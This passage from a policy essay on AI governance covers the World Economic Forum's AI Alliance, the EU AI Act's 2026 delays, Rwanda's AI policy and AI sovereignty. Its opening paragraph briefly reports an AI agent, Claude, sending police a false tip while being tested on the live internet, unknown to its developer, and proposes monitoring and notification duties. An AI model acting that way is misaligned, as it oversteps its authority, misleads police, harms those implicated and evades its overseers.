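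Under the white paper's first pillar, a government would check whether existing law fills the gap. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to give the police false information, but the offence requires a person who knows the information is false, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when Claude sent it. A legislature could close the gap with two fairly modest duties, requiring developers to monitor agents they test on the live internet and to notify anyone whose systems the agents improperly acted on. The Alliance could help with details such as which actions are serious enough to report.

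### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The EU has meanwhile tried adapting a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 with its duties due to apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The largest change is a delay for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit decisions. The requirements for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, or from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, 12 months later than planned. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

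The package also strengthens the Act by banning two more practices from 2 December 2026 and giving the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act's existing bans and its duties for general-purpose models still apply.

The delay partly supports Li's case. A detailed law needs technical standards, and people who understand the technology have to help write them, so the preparatory work she favours is necessary even for binding regulation. Because that work was late, companies got more time, and a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects in early 2027 will have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data. The white paper's strictest version of adaptive regulation would also require the EU to say beforehand what evidence would justify a delay. The EU had not done so, and it moved the dates by political agreement.

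### From governance to adoption

By December 2025 the Alliance had dropped "Governance" from its name. The Forum's page about the Alliance gives no reason, and its timeline uses the new name even for the 2023 launch.

The stated mission has changed too. The Innovator's introduction to its 2024 interview described an initiative to champion the responsible "design and release" of AI systems. The World Economic Forum now says the Alliance "drives the global adoption" of transparent and accountable AI. Its timeline for the first half of 2026 lists seven reports, mostly on adoption, infrastructure, investment and how companies should reorganise around AI. One is a playbook for the "trusted adoption, authorization and scaling" of agents. No title after the October 2024 white paper mentions regulation.

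The Alliance began by advising governments on rules and now mostly advises organisations on using AI, which is also what many of its corporate members sell. A critic could call this drift. Li's recent emphasis is similar. In May 2026, according to CGTN's *BizTalk special on AI Ep. 1* (2026), she said that deploying AI would take years and that more credible and scalable applications would continue to emerge.

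A defender could answer that the Alliance is building governance into the way people use AI. Applications were one of its original workstreams, and Li told The Innovator in 2024, well before the new name appeared, that "it's not just about governance" and that encouraging responsible adoption was key. The work on agents also includes governance. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context, and recommends proportionate safeguards. A company can apply these recommendations immediately, whereas a law might take three years.

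In her December 2025 review of the year, *From experimentation to infrastructure*, Li (2025) warned that oversight was lagging behind adoption and that organisations' responsible AI practices "remain immature". Her remedies were mostly practical, including sandboxes and the Alliance's responsible AI playbook, a set of nine "plays" for turning principles into practice. She described the EU's Act as a milestone but didn't ask other governments to follow it.

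The Alliance has continued to work on governance, as the defender says, but that work is now aimed less at people who can compel companies and more at people who decide whether to restrain themselves. If responsible practices are still immature after two and a half years of voluntary guidance, as Li says, the Alliance now has a stronger reason to give legislators more of its attention.

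## Including developing countries

Li wants AI governance to include developing countries, and she explained why in *Without inclusive AI, sustainable development is impossible*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National in January 2024. Li (2024) pointed out that most training data are in English, and that the places that need local innovation tend to lack internet access, computing power and training. She expected countries that already struggle to use AI to "probably fall further behind, unless some of these trends are actively reversed".

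This gap between countries is often called the AI divide. Li doesn't explain why it should widen when other technologies, such as mobile phones, became cheaper and spread. *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, suggests one reason is that data create value, which pays for collecting more data. Skilled workers also tend to move from developing to developed countries. But adapting an open model to a local language costs far less than training a new one, so the gap in using AI may narrow while the gap in building it grows.

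Li cares about both gaps. She told ET Edge Insights that most powerful models are built on English, Chinese and Spanish, and that India "should be able to build its own language models". She also wanted technology to reflect local culture and social values, which is a reason for countries to build AI as well as use it. But few developing countries could afford to spend as much as India. Its government launched a $1.3 billion programme in 2024, partly to expand domestic computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026).

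### Access and voice

"Inclusive" can mean that developing countries have access to AI, meaning the computing power, data, models and skills to use it, or that they have a voice in the rules. A country can have one without the other. For example, its government might use an American company's model for free but have no say in how the company tests it, or have a seat at the UN but lack the chips to run AI.

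Most of Li's proposals concern access. When she introduced the Alliance's first papers, Li asked the Forum's partners to contribute resources to widen access to data, models and computing power, and called for support for local training. Local-language models would also improve access and let a country decide what its own systems learn, but they wouldn't give it influence over anyone else's. In a December 2023 podcast, she spoke of a global perspective "that extends beyond technologically advanced nations", and her examples were again infrastructure and education (World Economic Forum, 2023).

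Li would give developing countries a voice mainly through a place in the Alliance. In The National, she also called for governments, business leaders and technical experts to create rules and norms on fair access to AI. Those governments could include developing countries' governments, but the proposal doesn't guarantee it.

Having a say in AI governance matters for developing countries because access to the technology doesn't solve every problem it causes. UNCTAD points out that many countries in the Global South supply rare-earth metals and content moderation for AI systems. If these countries have no part in writing the rules, the rules may neglect environmental damage from mining and poor working conditions, which cheaper computing power would do little to fix.

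### The eight components and the Blueprint

In late 2024 Li told The Innovator that the Alliance had recently started a workstream on inclusive AI. The workstream encourages governments to review their national AI strategies against eight components: data, computing power, models, applications, talent, innovation, industry and governance. The Alliance can then see where to support them. The first seven concern access. Governance could include a say in international rules, but in a national strategy it mostly means domestic ones.

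The World Economic Forum's *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies* (2025), written with the consultancy KPMG and with a foreword co-signed by Li, sets out nine objectives. Four are foundations: infrastructure, datasets, responsible models and investment. Three concern economic growth through AI in products and workflows, adoption across industries and public services, and entrepreneurship. The last two are skills and guardrails. Each objective has five capabilities.

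The most useful addition to Li's list is investment. The Forum and KPMG suggest infrastructure funds, regional investment pools and public-private partnerships. They also tell governments not to expect to achieve everything at once. But a finance minister with a small budget needs to know which of the 45 capabilities to pay for first, and the Blueprint mostly leaves that to each country. The Alliance planned to work out more details locally. According to Daily FT's *New global report charts path to AI competitiveness* (2025), the Alliance launched regional networks for the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia.

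### Rwanda's AI policy

Rwanda shows what a review against the eight components might find. Its government signed an agreement with the Forum in 2020 to establish a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution there, according to the OECD's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR)* (2025). The centre, the German development agency GIZ and The Future Society then helped draft *The National AI Policy* (2023) of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation. The ministry and the country's utilities regulator led the work, which involved more than 120 participants. The policy predates Li's list, so the components can be used to check it but weren't its source.

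- Data: The ministry planned standards for sharing data. UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026), a brief from the UN's development agency, found that data systems were still fragmented.
- Computing power: The ministry wanted affordable cloud computing and a plan for a data centre to serve the whole continent. More than 95% of the country now has 4G coverage, but UNDP found few of the specialised chips that AI needs. Universities and start-ups often rent expensive capacity abroad.
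- Models: None of the policy's 14 main recommendations was to build a Rwandan language model. Cenfri's *AI readiness starts with data capability* (2026) describes a country that uses foreign models such as ChatGPT but increasingly wants local systems.
- Applications: The policy's priority sectors include health and agriculture. Foreign partners are prominent here. Rwanda is working with the Gates Foundation and OpenAI on a programme called Horizon1000, the subject of Fairbanks's *Rwanda's next accomplishment*. In February 2026 it also signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic covering health, education and some public services, according to Capmad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*.
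- Talent: The ministry planned AI education from primary school to doctorates. UNDP reports that universities are adding courses, but that Rwanda still has too few experts and that officials' knowledge of AI is limited.
- Innovation: A new lab researches AI for health, agriculture and the environment. The International Science Council (2026) reports that the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian funder, paid to establish it.
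- Industry: The government promised to co-invest in AI companies. The number of start-ups has risen, but UNDP found that they often struggle to raise money because local investors don't know the business.
- Governance: The ministry proposed ethical guidelines and a Responsible AI Office. In June 2026 the Cabinet approved a separate National AI Agency to take over from the ministry's AI office, according to iAfrica.

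Rwanda has made its clearest progress on governance, which is relatively cheap, and remains weak on computing power and finance. This is roughly what one would expect from a policy that came with expert advice but little money. Three years after the policy was approved, UNDP was still recommending that the government put its implementation plan into operation.

The centre's role in the policy is good evidence that the Forum's network can influence a government. It is weaker evidence that the network's advice narrows the AI divide, because Rwanda was already investing heavily in digital infrastructure and had a data protection law by 2021.

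Rwanda also wants to help shape AI principles internationally. This is the final recommendation of its AI policy, which lists the World Economic Forum's earlier AI alliance as one place to do so. In the Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said the country had joined the AI Governance Alliance so that it and its region "do not play catch up".

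### Who takes part and who pays

The Forum had invited 30 or more governments to join the Alliance's work, but Li didn't tell The Innovator which ones or how many had accepted. The Forum doesn't appear to have published a list, so outsiders can't tell how many of these governments are from developing countries.

The people whom the World Economic Forum consulted on the Blueprint give a rough idea of how far developing countries were included. The Blueprint names 32 contributors besides Forum and KPMG staff. Seven worked for organisations in the Gulf states, four for Indian companies or Microsoft's Indian business, and two for the Rwandan centre. The list includes no other African organisation and no Latin American ones. The only contributors from government ministries or agencies came from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. The group was more varied than a meeting of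 Silicon Valley companies, but the poorest countries had very little part in a paper meant to help them.

Li asks partners to pay for access but doesn't suggest how much, and no partner has to contribute. In Rwanda, donors and AI companies provide much of this access. The agreement with Anthropic, for example, includes credits for government developers. Such help is valuable, but it can end, leaving a government to pay for tools that its clinics and schools have come to rely on. It could also make a government reluctant to criticise its supplier. There is no sign that this has happened in Rwanda, but the risk is a reason not to treat access to AI as a substitute for a say in how AI is governed.

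### The United Nations route

UNCTAD reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The seven include the OECD and G20 principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The figure somewhat overstates these countries' exclusion, because it leaves out UN agreements such as the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021.

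UNCTAD also names the Alliance among several industry initiatives that it considers important but says "lack broad representation". It adds that even the more inclusive ones involve at most a few hundred entities, mainly from developed countries. Calling the Alliance an industry initiative is a little unfair, given its mixed membership, but the Blueprint's list of contributors is consistent with the complaint about representation.

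UNCTAD proposes widening access through a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments jointly fund. The computers could be spread over several countries. UNCTAD also wants a global hub for technical advice and training, and more cooperation among developing countries, which could pool their resources to negotiate better terms with technology companies.

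The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN member states agreed to establish in September 2024, gives developing countries a voice. Every state has a seat by right, so a poor country can take part without an invitation or a company's sponsorship. This is the UN's main advantage over the Alliance. But the Dialogue is a place for discussion and can't bind anyone, and a small delegation may lack the expertise to use its seat well.

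The Alliance's advantage is its closeness to the companies that own the computers used for AI. UNCTAD cites figures showing that industry spent over $340 billion on AI in 2021, compared with $1.5 billion by US government agencies outside defence and $1.1 billion by the European Commission. Unless governments spend far more, developing countries will depend on companies for most of their access to computing power. UNCTAD partly accepts this, since it recommends public-private partnerships for infrastructure. A government could sensibly seek computing power through the Forum and debate rules at the UN.

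Rivalry between the United States and China makes both routes harder. The World Economic Forum estimates that the two countries account for about 65% of investment across the AI supply chain since 2010. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them as moving further apart. In September 2025 a senior US official, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI, while China has proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Unless both countries take part, the UN can help the rest agree on common positions, but it can't set rules that cover the leading developers.

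The Alliance doesn't need either government's consent, and its 2024 working group included people from both Microsoft and Tencent. The rivalry can still affect it, because governments control exports of advanced chips and can overrule any company's promise of access. The rivalry may help some developing countries bargain, as long as each side wants their business and neither makes them choose.

### Advice on AI sovereignty

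AI sovereignty roughly means a country's control over the AI systems it depends on. The 2025 Blueprint presented several ways to get computing power, from sharing data centres with neighbours to keeping chip design and manufacturing at home. In a January 2026 paper, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain wrote more bluntly that "full AI sovereignty is not feasible". They recommended "strategic interdependence", in which countries invest where they have an advantage and rely on trusted partners for the rest. Li co-signed the paper's foreword.

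A country that is just starting out and is short of energy, land or capital would concentrate on applications in fields such as farming and health. It would adapt open models or a partner's, and pay for computing power as it used it. A country with plenty of all three could build data centres and sell capacity to its neighbours. Rwanda hopes to host a continental data centre, which fits the second strategy, but it is short of finance, which favours the first.

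This advice suits the companies that sell computing power, many of which belong to the Alliance, but others share their view. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues (2026) propose "managed interdependence" and warn that governments pursuing sovereign AI can waste public money on duplicate or stranded facilities.

Countries that share computing infrastructure risk becoming dependent on whoever owns it. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, acknowledge that sharing can create "new forms of lock-in" and isn't automatically cheaper or safer. They want countries to settle three things before signing an agreement: whose law applies if laws conflict or a government invokes emergency powers, who can physically enter the facility and how it protects data during processing, and how the customer can audit the arrangement and leave it.

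One option they discuss is a digital embassy, where a country keeps data abroad under agreed legal protections, as Estonia does in Luxembourg. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) followed in May with a framework for such arrangements. Li and Mueller ask for "enforceable safeguards", a clearer call for binding commitments than Li makes in most of her work on AI companies. A small country may struggle to obtain such safeguards alone, which is a good argument for UNCTAD's idea of negotiating jointly.

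The sovereignty advice gives smaller countries a more realistic plan for access to AI and some control over what they use, but it does much less to help them influence international rules. The Forum and Bain set five priorities for policy-makers, covering national strategy, partnerships, investment, compatible infrastructure, and data and applications, but seeking a say in those rules is not among them.
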